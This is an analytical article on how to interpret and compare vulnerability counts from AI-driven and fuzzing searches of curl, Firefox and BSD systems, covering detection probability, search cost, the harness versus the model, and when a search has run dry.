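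The rate of change varies greatly between projects. At least 61% of the lines in OpenBSD at the end of Ozment and Schechter's study had not changed in seven and a half years, whereas curl's developers have written each line about four times on average. But we can't assume a fixed number of new flaws per changed line, because Ozment and Schechter found no significant correlation between lines changed and flaws introduced across the eight OpenBSD versions old enough to compare. Version 2.4 had by far the highest density, with 33 reported vulnerabilities per million new or altered lines. It had added encryption software, which may have led more people to search it for flaws.

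### What to record

Anyone who compares counts from two codebases should describe what happened to each before the search. The most useful items are these:

| Item | What to record | Why the item alone can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Years in OSS-Fuzz or a similar service, and the parts that the fuzzers build | SQLite's fuzzers left out the extension with the flaw |
| Code coverage | The share of lines that the tests run, by component | A line may fail for only one value in thousands |
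| Computing hours | Hours for each tool, with its settings | Extra hours bring fewer and fewer finds |
| Audits | Dates, length, scope, and results, including private ones | OpenBSD's developers fixed many flaws without reporting them |
| Earlier AI scans | Model, harness, date and files searched | A later model may detect other kinds of flaw |
| Fixes | The share of findings that the maintainers have fixed | A poor fix can leave the flaw in place |
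| New code | Lines added or changed each year, by component | The number of flaws per changed line varies |
| Hardening | Each defence, its date and the code it covers | The defence may have gaps |

The model at the start of this section assumes that maintainers fix every reported bug. Lbath and colleagues report, however, that projects in OSS-Fuzz fixed 71% of reported bugs within 90 days, while Linux kernel developers fixed only 26% of the reports from syzbot, an automated fuzzing service, in the same time. A reported flaw is no longer latent, but another tool can still find it until someone fixes it.

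It would be convenient to combine all of this into one maturity score and divide by it. The formula would even provide one, the product of the terms (1 − d), if anyone knew the detection probabilities. But these differ between kinds of flaw as well as between searches. Suppose that two codebases each start with 100 memory errors and 100 logic errors. Years of fuzzing remove 90% of the memory errors from one and none of its logic errors. An audit removes 30% of the memory errors and 60% of the logic errors from the other. Both now have 110 flaws, so their scores would be equal. Two tools then search them:

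| Expected finds | Fuzzed code (10 memory, 100 logic) | Audited code (70 memory, 40 logic) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that detects 50% of memory errors and 10% of logic errors | 15 | 39 |
| Tool that detects 10% of memory errors and 50% of logic errors | 51 | 27 |

The fuzzed code is the harder target for the tool that is good at finding memory errors and the easier one for the tool that is good at finding logic errors, so no single difficulty score for each codebase could correct both tools' counts.

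## How much do money, time and tooling explain?

The chance of finding a flaw also depends on how often a tool searches the same code. If one run finds a particular flaw with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent runs finds it is:

**detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If a model has a 5% chance of finding a flaw in one run, it has a 64% chance of finding it at least once in 20 runs. Someone who can afford 20 runs per file can therefore expect to find about 13 times as many such flaws as someone who runs the same model once. In practice the gain is smaller, because a model that misreads a piece of code once may misread it every time.

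A single discovery can take many repeated runs. In Anthropic's search of the operating system OpenBSD, Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total. The best find was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw, a thousand runs would have had only a 63% chance.

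### What went into each search

Mozilla's search for bugs in Firefox was a long engineering project. At first, its engineers used simple prompts, essentially telling the model that a piece of code contained a bug and asking it to find the bug and build a test. They then added a harness, software to direct and filter the model's work, with constant feedback from the colleagues who had to fix the bugs. Mozilla thinks other projects could reuse the harness but not the whole process around it, which depends on Firefox's own code, tools and procedures.

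Many of the hundred or more people who contributed code wrote or reviewed fixes rather than looking for bugs, and others tested the fixes or managed the releases. Their work still affects the total, because the 271 bugs are those Mozilla fixed in one release. A smaller team with the same findings would have fixed fewer by the same date.

After the curl scan, nobody used the security team's verdict on the five findings as feedback to adjust the prompts and search again. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg hoped for more scans with Mythos and other models, "over and over until they truly stop finding new problems".

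Neither project has published the number of runs or the computing cost, so nobody can correct the two totals for effort.

### From 22 to 271

It is tempting to read the twelvefold rise in Firefox finds as a measure of how much better Mythos Preview is than Opus 4.6, but several other things changed between the two searches:

| What changed | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Likely effect on the twelvefold ratio |
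|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Anthropic's | Mozilla's, tuned to Firefox | Raises it |
| Amount of searching | Two weeks, nearly 6,000 files | Not published, on many machines at once | Probably raises it |
| Version of Firefox | Current in early 2026 | About two releases later | Small, through newly written code |
| Earlier fixes | None from Anthropic's models | Many, including the 22 | Lowers it |
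| Who submitted the bugs | Outside researchers | Mozilla's own engineers | Unknown |

In November 2026, OpenAI said that its security model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). That is fewer than the 271 Mythos Preview found, but Mozilla had already fixed hundreds of bugs by the time of OpenAI's announcement, which explains the gap better than a difference in skill. Judged by raw counts, GPT-6 Cyber would be less than a third as good as Mythos Preview, just as Mythos Preview would be twelve times as good as Opus 4.6, which found 22.

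In Carlini and colleagues' experiment on OSS-Fuzz projects, Mythos Preview caused 2.2 to 2.4 times as many mild crashes as Opus 4.6. If the same ratio held in Firefox, Opus 4.6 would have found 114 to 125 bugs under the conditions in which Mythos Preview found 271. As a rough estimate, the model would then account for a factor of a little over two, and everything else for a factor of five to six.

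This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Causing a crash in a small library is a different task from escaping a browser's sandbox, and a better model may gain more from a harness that lets it test its ideas. The ratio also depends on how hard the test is. In a later version of Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz benchmark, Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of attempts and Opus 4.8, a successor to Opus 4.6, in 61.5%. That ratio is only 1.25, but the highest possible ratio to Opus 4.8 on this test was 1.63, because scores cannot exceed 100%.

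Of the bugs Mozilla fixed in April, Mythos Preview found about 308 and other models in the same harness found about 37. The shared harness makes this look like a more direct comparison, but Mozilla doesn't say how much searching each model did, and it may have already fixed many of the bugs Opus 4.6 found in February and March.

The model version may also matter, because Mozilla used an early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal version from the much stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. If Mozilla had the weaker version, the 271 Firefox bugs came from a less capable model than the single curl vulnerability did.

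Mozilla could settle most of this by running Opus 4.6 on the Firefox code as it was just before the Mythos Preview evaluation, with the same harness, files and number of runs. If Opus 4.6 found 120 of the bugs, the change of model would account for a factor of about 2.3, and if it found 200, a factor of about 1.4. Opus 4.6 came out before Mozilla published the fixes, so the test would be fair as long as the model had no internet access during the search.

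### A surge in flaws and a surge in spending

Epoch AI, a research organisation, looked for the effect of Mythos Preview across the industry by counting new CVEs of high or critical severity at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with Project Glasswing.

Anthropic offered its Glasswing partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, added to the spending. The OpenBSD search cost less than $20 per run, and at that rate $100 million would pay for more than five million runs. Organisations that suddenly search this much would probably find many more flaws even with an older model. If their search effort also rose 3.6-fold, the May figure would be consistent with no improvement in the model. Nobody has published how much of the credit the partners had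 used by May.

Epoch AI therefore considers it unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget. Some partners were enthusiastic, but they had received free credits. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage here comes more from raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious. The evidence on severity is mixed. Carlini and colleagues report that security contractors' ratings exactly matched the model's in 89% of 198 reports, but Garrity's later figures suggest that maintainers upheld at most 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings.

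Epoch AI reached a much firmer conclusion about exploits. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and fitted a trend to the scores since early 2025. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can attack a known weakness. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model from the same spring, was about three months ahead. Every model faces the same tasks on these benchmarks, so a surge in partners' spending can't produce the result.

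### What does a confirmed vulnerability cost?

Costs allow a fairer comparison than totals if they include people's time. The formula that Pesoli and colleagues use for a finding that maintainers accept is, in words:

**cost per confirmed vulnerability = (generation + validation + packaging + triage) / (candidates × confirmation rate)**

Generation is the cost of running the model and its tools. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. A run that reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $12.50. Validation means reproducing candidates and removing duplicates, which takes time for every candidate, including false ones. Packaging means preparing patches and tests, and triage is the maintainers' work on accepted findings.

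Anthropic has published the cost of a few searches, but only for the model's share of the work:

| Search | Runs | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, Mythos Preview | 1,000 | Under $20,000 | Several dozen findings |
| FFmpeg, Mythos Preview | Several hundred | About $10,000 | Several important vulnerabilities and many other bugs |
| Exploits for Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 | Several hundred | About $4,000 | Two exploits |

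Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48 and calculate that each reported finding in OpenBSD cost at most $417 to $833. If OpenBSD's developers accepted about one in five findings, as Mozilla did for Opus 4.6, each confirmed vulnerability would cost at most roughly $2,100 to $4,200, excluding the cost of validation.

The cost of the Opus 4.6 scan of Firefox is not public. Pesoli and colleagues try a range of $5,000 to $20,000 for the model, and assume that an expert costing $100 to $250 an hour spends half an hour to two hours on each of the 112 reports. The model would then cost $227 to $909 per accepted vulnerability, and validation another $255 to $2,545. The only published hint is a statement in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that finding a vulnerability was an order of magnitude cheaper than creating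 an exploit. At about $2,000 per exploit, that suggests around $200 per vulnerability, close to the low estimate of $227 for the model.

Staff time is probably Mozilla's main expense. 何 (2026) reports in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* that OpenAI and Anthropic provided their models for free, while the share of Firefox's engineering effort spent on security fixes rose from about 10% to 27% within a year.

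A tool can easily find more vulnerabilities and still be the more expensive one per find. Suppose that two tools search the same codebase and that checking a candidate takes an hour and costs $150. The costs of packaging and triage are similar for each accepted flaw, so the example leaves them out:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,000 at $20 | 400 at $5 |
| Cost of the model | $40,000 | $2,000 |
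| Candidates | 300 | 50 |
| Cost of validation | $45,000 | $7,500 |
| Confirmation rate | 20% | 40% |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 60 | 20 |
| Cost per confirmed vulnerability | $1,417 | $475 |

Tool A finds 60 vulnerabilities and tool B finds 20, but each one costs three times as much to find with tool A. If tool A's 60 include all of tool B's 20, finding the other 40 costs an extra $75,500, or almost $1,900 each. That may still be good value if they include a flaw that would let attackers into millions of machines.

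Tool B's lower cost per find doesn't prove that it's better either. With tool A's $85,000 budget, tool B could search about nine times as much, but many of the extra runs would find the same 20 flaws again.

Something similar happened in a controlled test by Team Atlanta, the group that won a US government competition for automated security tools. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes a benchmark of 54 vulnerabilities in 22 Java projects, some real and some that people had planted. The group's system, Gondar, combines language models with a fuzzer. To score, it had to produce an input that actually triggered the flaw:

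| Search | Flaws triggered | Total cost | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer alone, large run | 8 | $3,264 | $408 |
| Gondar with GPT-5-nano, a very cheap model | 27 | $182 | $6.74 |
| Gondar with GLM-5, an open model | 35 | $392 | $11.21 |
| Gondar with three leading models of 2025 | 37 to 41 | About $2,400 to $3,100 | $66 to $74 |

The leading models found the most flaws and cost about six times as much per flaw as GLM-5. The best of them triggered six more flaws than GLM-5, at roughly $400 for each additional flaw. Giving the fuzzer more computing power and time did not increase the number of flaws it triggered. It triggered eight flaws on 50 processor cores in 24 hours, the same number as on three cores in 12 hours. In half of the tests, the fuzzer took 15 minutes or less to reach 95% of the code it would ever reach.

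### The system or the model?

AISLE, one of the companies whose tools had searched curl, argues that Mythos Preview matters less than the system around it. Its founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, has an interest in this view because AISLE sells such a system. The system combines several companies' models with open ones trained on AISLE's own expertise, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). The AI developer Cohere has since bought the company, according to Nichols' *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026). Anthropic has the opposite interest because it sells Mythos Preview.

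In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview, extracted the relevant code, and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, found a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, where code copied network data into a 128-byte space without checking the data's length. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. To find it, a model has to realise that the numbers labelling network data wrap around, so one number can seem both below and above the expected range. Only one of the eight worked out the whole flaw.

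Fort acknowledged that these were not searches of a whole codebase. The prompt for the FreeBSD flaw explained that the length came from the network. Recognising a flaw in a chosen extract is easier because the model doesn't have to decide where to look and isn't penalised for reporting flaws everywhere.

Suppose a model flags every flawed function but also 5% of the sound ones. It would get a perfect score on extracts that all contain a flaw. In a codebase of 100,000 functions with 20 flaws, it would report all 20 along with about 5,000 false alarms, so about 0.4% of its reports would be confirmed.

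Fort's next test suggests that this is a real problem. At a reader's suggestion, Fort gave six models the corrected FreeBSD code three times each. Three reported the flaw every time, although it was no longer there, and only one made no mistakes on either the original or the corrected code. Fort took this as further evidence that the system matters, since something has to filter out such errors.

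Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much it helps to be shown the right function. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning software, asked five models to find the same two flaws, first in the whole file and then in the function alone. Each model had eight attempts at each task. The table shows how often three leading models gave the flaw as their main finding. For OpenBSD, it counts only answers that included at least two of the flaw's three components:

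| Model | OpenBSD, file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, file | FreeBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Even giving a model a whole file narrows the search a lot, because a real search begins with thousands of files. The results undermine the claim that any model can easily find these flaws, but they don't show that Mythos Preview is better, because Semgrep didn't test it with the same prompts. They also partly support Fort, since many of these failures would become successes if a system picked out promising functions first.

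Fort answered the objection by building such a system, a scanner of about 1,700 lines of code described in *System Over Model*. It sends every file to a very cheap model, GPT-5.4-nano, which describes what the file does, looks for flaws, and then checks its own findings in several rounds. In ten hours the scanner covered the whole FreeBSD kernel, which has 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. Hundreds of findings passed the checks, and people reviewed the best 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Several were real bugs, and FreeBSD's developers had confirmed some of them by the time Fort published the results. A possible vulnerability about 26 years old was still under investigation.

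This is much better evidence than the extracts, because nobody told the model where to look. The scanner also found the known FreeBSD flaw in two out of three tries with GPT-5.4-nano. But Fort reports no such test for the harder OpenBSD flaw. He also says the scanner would probably miss many of the complex logical bugs that AISLE's full system has found.

Fort puts the total cost of the models for this work at under $100, not counting people's time. At Pesoli and colleagues' rates, reviewing 40 candidates would cost between $2,000 and $20,000, so the models would account for little of the total cost.

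An outside test shows how large the reviewing problem can be. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner with two small open models on the roughly 50 files around the known FreeBSD flaw. Both models missed the flaw in the first full run. In repeated tests on the right file, one found it 17 times out of 17, and the other kept it in 11 of 14 rounds of checking, so a single run would have been a poor guide to either model. False alarms were the more persistent problem. The first model's run ended with 30 supposedly valid findings, only one of which was a real defect.

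The tester, who teaches a course on building such systems, then added a step that required the model to show that an attacker could reach each flaw. This cut the 30 findings to five. When given the known flaw separately, the step kept it every time. Since the model stayed the same, the improvement came entirely from the system.

In *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, Vidoc Security makes a similar case to AISLE's, using GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 to look for flaws Anthropic had already described. Pesoli and colleagues object to treating this kind of repetition as discovery. Once people know the answer, they can choose files, prompts and checks that suit it, so some of the skill comes from the system rather than the model. They argue that a better measure is how much time and money a system needs to find something useful without guidance.

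Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE found three more confirmed vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its own work there. So a good system without Mythos Preview can find flaws that Anthropic's search missed. AISLE's full system also uses large models, however, so these results don't show that small models are enough.

Team Atlanta's benchmark is more informative here because it varied the model and the system separately. Replacing the best leading model with GLM-5 reduced the number of flaws from 41 to 35, and replacing it with GPT-5-nano reduced the number to 27. Removing the part of Gondar that turns a promising input into a working attack reduced the number from 37 to 18. In this test, removing one component of the system caused a larger drop than switching to a very cheap model. However, Team Atlanta built the system it was testing. The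 leading models it tested were also older than Mythos Preview, so the gap between the best and cheapest models may have grown since.

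## What does a result of one or zero show?

Mythos Preview's single accepted flaw in curl could mean that the code was nearly clean or that the model was weak. The flaws people found later help test both explanations, because many were already in the code when the model searched it in May.

### curl from June to November

curl's next release, on 24 June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project at the time. AISLE (2026) had found six of them with its own system. By its count, the next most successful AI company found three, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each. Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, describes the 18 as additional to the flaw that Mythos Preview had found, but that flaw is one of the 18.

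The volume of reports had exhausted the maintainers, so Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the project would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August. July's figures therefore dipped because of this pause, not because of the code or the tools.

August was quiet too. In the August 23, 2026 issue of *Daniel's week*, his regular email to subscribers, Stenberg said few reports were arriving and the team had confirmed no new vulnerabilities that week. The next day, he wrote on Mastodon that neither Mythos nor Zeropath could find anything more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security had no findings listed. Only three CVEs were waiting for the next release.

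AISLE then ran its system on curl. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that Stenberg posted a new score the following day, with 0 for Mythos and 29 for AISLE. The 29 were candidates, and within days curl's security team accepted six of AISLE's reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Fort counts the six among the 29 but also says that three of them arrived on 26 and 27 August, after Stenberg's post, so six out of 29 is only a rough confirmation rate.

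The September release had ten CVEs and left a long queue of unassessed reports, most of them from AISLE. In late May, the project had estimated that it might publish 55 CVEs in 2026, but by 18 September it already had 65 published or pending (*Daniel's week* of September 18, 2026). The October release set another record with 24 (Stenberg's *curl 8.23.0*, 2026), and AISLE claimed 18 of those (75%) in its press release of 14 October. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg credits the company with a total of 35 curl CVEs, more than any other group or person. That matches AISLE's announcements of five in 2025, six in June, six in September and 18 in October.

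In late October, curl joined OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning important open-source projects. The scanner's first email, on 5 November, listed 45 candidates, one rated medium severity and the rest low. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all at low severity. They judged 36 to be plain bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining candidate had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

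| Date in 2026 | Event | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Report from the Mythos Preview scan | 1 accepted |
| 24 June | Version 8.21.0 | 18 published |
| 1 July to 3 August | Pause in reporting | None |
| 24 August | Three AI tools find nothing more | 3 pending |
| 2 September | Version 8.22.0 | 10 published |
| 14 October | Version 8.23.0 | 24 published |
| 14 November | Queue for the next release | 18 pending |

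The releases and the queue account for most of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed in 2026 by mid-November.

### Was curl nearly clean in May?

The three releases after the May report fixed 52 vulnerabilities, and another 18 were in the queue in mid-November. The Mythos Preview scan had found one of these 70.

Not all 70 flaws were in the code on 6 May. curl's developers make about 11 commits (recorded changes to the code) a day, or roughly 2,100 between the report and mid-November, and some of these will have introduced new flaws. But many were much older. About half of the flaws most recently added to curl's list as of early September had been in the code for at least three years.

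The oldest of them counts especially against the idea that the model had found nearly everything. A program can prove its identity to a server with a certificate and a private key, and curl could reuse an existing connection even after the program had changed either of them. AISLE found this flaw, CVE-2026-8932, which had been in every release since March 2001. The May scan had searched specifically for wrongly reused connections but missed this flaw.

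If we cautiously assume that only half of the other 69 vulnerabilities were in the code in May, the scan found one of about 36, or 3%. The true share would be even lower if curl also had flaws that nobody has found yet. In autumn, curl changed its rules and began to reject more of the far-fetched reports that it would once have rated low. The later total would therefore have been higher by May's standards, so the rule change doesn't support the idea that the code was nearly clean.

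More plausibly, curl had hardly any serious flaws. Nearly all of the year's vulnerabilities were of low or medium severity, and Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) notes that new findings tend to be less serious. The important exception was a high-severity flaw, explained in Stenberg's *A UAF turned RCE*, that made curl bring its October release forward. A malicious server lets curl start an upload, pauses it, sends part of a reply and then cancels the transfer while keeping the connection open. curl cleans up after the transfer but keeps one reference to memory it no longer owns. When the program later shuts curl down, new data from the server can end up in that memory, and curl may then run the attacker's code.

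The attack needs an upload of about 135 kilobytes and a very specific arrangement of memory, which differs between systems. Stenberg thinks a crash is the most likely outcome, which is why the flaw is not rated critical. Still, one such flaw matters more to most users than a dozen obscure ones, but a raw count treats each flaw equally.

### How likely is an empty result?

Let V be the number of latent vulnerabilities in a codebase and d the detection probability. Assume for simplicity that the search covers all of the code, that maintainers accept every real find, and that the search finds or misses each flaw independently. It misses one flaw with probability 1 − d, so:

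**chance of finding none = (1 − d)^V**

**chance of finding exactly one = V × d × (1 − d)^(V − 1)**

The chance of finding none is 100% if V is zero, however good the search is. It is also 100% if d is zero, however bad the code is. Less extreme combinations can be just as hard to tell apart:

| | Nearly clean code, strong search | Flawed code, weak search |
|---|---|---|
| Latent vulnerabilities | 2 | 70 |
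| Detection probability | 50% | 2% |
| Chance of finding none | 0.5² = 25% | 0.98⁷⁰ = 24% |
| Chance of finding exactly one | 50% | 35% |

A result of zero alone gives no reason to prefer either explanation. A result of one favours the nearly clean code, but only by a factor of about 1.4, so anyone with good reason to expect many flaws should barely change their mind.

An empty result does rule out some combinations. If the search had a good chance of finding each flaw, there can't be many left. The table gives the largest number of flaws for which a zero would still have at least a 5% chance:

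| Detection probability | Largest number of flaws |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 2% | 148 |
| 1% | 298 |

For small values of d, the limit is about 3/d. Finding zero vulnerabilities is therefore strong evidence that there are few if the search detects half of all flaws, but it is compatible with almost 300 if the search detects 1%. A project can't determine which row it is in from the result alone.

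The independence assumption also makes zeros look more informative than they are. A search can fail entirely, for example if the operator points the model at the wrong files or gives it a prompt that excludes logic errors. If half of all searches fail this way and the other half detect 4% of flaws, the average detection rate is still 2%, but the chance of finding none of 70 flaws rises from 24% to 53%.

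Later finds can be related in the opposite direction, since one discovery often leads to others. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg writes that whenever curl publishes new CVEs, many researchers give them to their AI models and look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. People who searched curl in September therefore had clues that nobody had in May. The May scan used curl's older CVEs in the same way, but by mid-October there were about 50 more.

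### Was the model weak?

The 3% estimate is for a single scan. Twenty scans could find up to 46% of the flaws, so a capable model could still have a low detection rate in one scan.

The August results are harder to discount. AISLE reported its six flaws within three days of Stenberg's post, and curl's developers would have made only about 30 commits in that time. The flaws were therefore almost certainly in the code when the other tools found nothing. With a 50% chance of finding each one, Mythos would have missed all six only 1.6% of the time.

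Fort argues that this comparison is unusually clean because Stenberg had published the zeros before AISLE had any results, and because curl's maintainers decided which of AISLE's reports counted. Both are good reasons. A company that runs its own comparison can choose a weak competitor after seeing its own results, but AISLE couldn't do that here.

Fort's conclusion that AISLE beat Anthropic and OpenAI "six to zero" still has several problems. One is that the score covers only flaws that remained in late August. Suppose a tool finds 24 of 30 flaws, and the maintainers fix them. A second scan with the same tool finds nothing, and then a rival finds the other six. The rival wins that round 6–0, although the first tool has found four times as many flaws. But this probably explains only a little of curl's result. At most four of the ten CVEs in the September release came from anyone other than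 AISLE, and researchers using Anthropic's models had only one in June. Mythos may have helped the maintainers fix other mistakes before they reached a release, and those would not appear in the CVE list.

The searches were also not described in enough detail to compare them. Anthropic had replaced Mythos Preview by August, and Stenberg's short post, as Fort quotes it, gives no version, settings or number of runs. AISLE's effort is unknown beyond Stenberg's remark that several of its engineers spent a lot of time and energy on curl over about a year.

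Fort's post also ends with an advertisement for a code audit, and curl uses AISLE's product. AISLE's customer page about curl compares its 17 CVEs up to September with the single one from Mythos, which it dates to June instead of May. But AISLE's 17 came from about a year of work, while the Mythos result came from one scan on one day. If AISLE had found nothing in August, it would probably not have written about it, and nobody knows how many other people scanned curl, found nothing and didn't report it. The six vulnerabilities are still real, and people with no stake in AISLE have been impressed by its work. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, replied to Stenberg that the same thing was happening there.

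Then, on 15 September, Luna Tong at Anthropic reported the high-severity flaw after finding it with OSS-Scanner. The flaw was probably already in the code on 24 August, when curl was only days from a release. So three weeks after Mythos had reportedly stopped finding flaws, another search by Anthropic, its maker, found the worst curl vulnerability in years. *Daniel's week* of November 14, 2026 gives this discovery as the reason curl joined the scanning service.

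Stenberg presumes that OSS-Scanner uses Anthropic's models, but doesn't think the company has said which one or how often it repeats its scans. If the scanner uses a version of Mythos, the zero in August was mainly a result of how someone had used the model. If it uses a newer and better model, the zero might reflect a limit of the earlier model that Anthropic has since overcome.

The flaw also makes it harder to judge AISLE by the same rule. AISLE's engineers were searching curl intensively in the weeks before 15 September, and either they missed this flaw or Anthropic found it first. AISLE has 24 CVEs in the September and October releases and Anthropic's scanner has one, but that one is more severe than any of the 24.

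OSS-Scanner's five confirmed vulnerabilities in November show that AISLE's long search had not found everything in curl either, although some of the five may be in code that changed after that search. The yield was low mainly because 80% of the candidates were plain bugs, compared with an average of about 43% for the vulnerability reports that curl had received earlier in the year. curl's stricter rules probably lowered it further. Stenberg aims to refuse more reports of flaws that would never affect a real user, but the project can't dismiss every low-severity flaw, because someone else could assign it a CVE number on appeal. Nobody has re-judged the 45 by May's rules, so we can't tell how many the project would have accepted then.

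### When has a search run dry?

Stenberg's tools had apparently stopped finding anything by 24 August. Maintainers in that position would want to know the chance that one more run will find something new. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies a method from ecology to this question. A biologist who catches insects in a forest can estimate the chance that the next one belongs to a species not yet in the collection. In fuzzing, each generated input corresponds to an insect, and its species is the path it takes through the program, together with whether the program crashes.

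The chance that the next input belongs to a new species is called the discovery probability. The Good–Turing estimate of it is very simple:

**discovery probability ≈ f₁ / n**

Here n is the number of inputs so far, and f₁ is the number of species that have turned up exactly once. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably others just as rare that haven't turned up yet. If every species has turned up many times, a new one is unlikely.

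The same idea works for repeated runs of a language model. Suppose that two searches each consist of 200 runs, and every run ends with either one flaw or none:

| | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that found a flaw | 50 | 50 |
| Different flaws found | 8 | 8 |
| Flaws found in only one run | 6 | 0 |
| Discovery probability | 6/200 = 3% | About 0% |

Each search found eight distinct flaws. In search A, two flaws account for 44 of the successful runs and the other six turned up once each, so about one in every 33 further runs should find a new flaw. In search B, the runs keep finding the same eight flaws, so more runs would probably waste money.

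Böhme's main example is a week of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, an image-reading library, with the fuzzer AFL. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. That gives an estimated discovery probability of 7 in a million, or one new path about every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimate had fallen to one new path every 15 minutes.

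The time since the last discovery, which people often use to judge progress, would have been badly misleading here. AFL had found its latest new path 18 minutes before the 12-hour mark, when new paths were still common, but only 31 seconds before the 24-hour mark, when they were much rarer. Böhme found that estimates based on this time could jump by up to four orders of magnitude within seconds. For the same reason, curl's quiet week in late August was a poor guide.

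libjpeg-turbo didn't crash once during the week, so a count of crashes would have been zero throughout. Böhme gets around this by counting harmless paths as species too. As Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, explains, the first input to cause an error would have to belong to a new species. The chance of a first error therefore can't be higher than the chance of a new species, which after 24 hours was about 8 in ten million per input. It may be far lower, because most new paths are harmless.

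Scans with language models rarely come with such a record. If the only outcomes are "flaw" and "no flaw", and all of several runs find nothing, the estimate is zero whether there were three runs or three thousand. An upper limit is more useful. For n independent runs that all find nothing, the 95% limit on the chance that the next run finds something is:

**upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

That is 95% after one run, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. A single empty scan is therefore almost no evidence even about what the next scan of the same kind will find. A harness could provide more evidence by recording every possible bug the model flags, including those it later rejects. If the model keeps flagging new ones, the search is not exhausted, even if none has proved real so far.

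Even a good estimate applies only to the method that produced it. Böhme notes that AFL can generate only the inputs that its mutation rules can produce from its starting files, and that the statistics cover only those inputs. They also cover only flaws that the testing tool can recognise, which for most fuzzers excludes mistakes like curl's wrongly reused connections.

AFL's inputs aren't fully independent either, since it builds new ones from earlier ones that did something interesting. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing and found them still reasonably accurate, improving with more inputs. Nobody seems to have done a similar test for language models searching for vulnerabilities. A new prompt, harness or model version can change a language model's chance of finding each flaw, so runs from before and after such a change don't belong in the same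 estimate.

curl in late August is a good example of how far apart two methods can be. Another run of Mythos or Codex Security with the same settings would probably have found nothing new. On the same code, in the same week, AISLE's system found six new vulnerabilities.

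## What happens when several tools search the same code?

The August scans of curl ran one after another, so the maintainers had already fixed the flaws other tools found before AISLE's system searched the code. A comparison is more informative when the tools search the same code over the same period and somebody checks which flaws were found by more than one tool. Google and the security company Echo each published a comparison of this kind in autumn 2026.

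### A fuzzer and an AI agent in Chrome

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google runs on V8, the part of Chrome that executes JavaScript and WebAssembly. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs. Many copies run continuously, and the first usually start testing a change within a few hours. Big Sleep, the AI agent that found the SQLite flaw in 2024, runs once a day with instructions to review the latest changes and write a test for any bug it finds. Both tools send their results to ClusterFuzz, which sorts the crashes and files reports in Chrome's bug tracker.

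This arrangement removes most of the differences that spoiled the comparison of Firefox and curl. Both tools look for flaws in the same newly written code, and both tools' reports go to the same developers. The figures cover April to September 2026, because Big Sleep's automatic searches began only in April. Even so, the lead changes hands twice, depending on which reports count:

| What counts | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep | Leader |
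|---|---|---|---|
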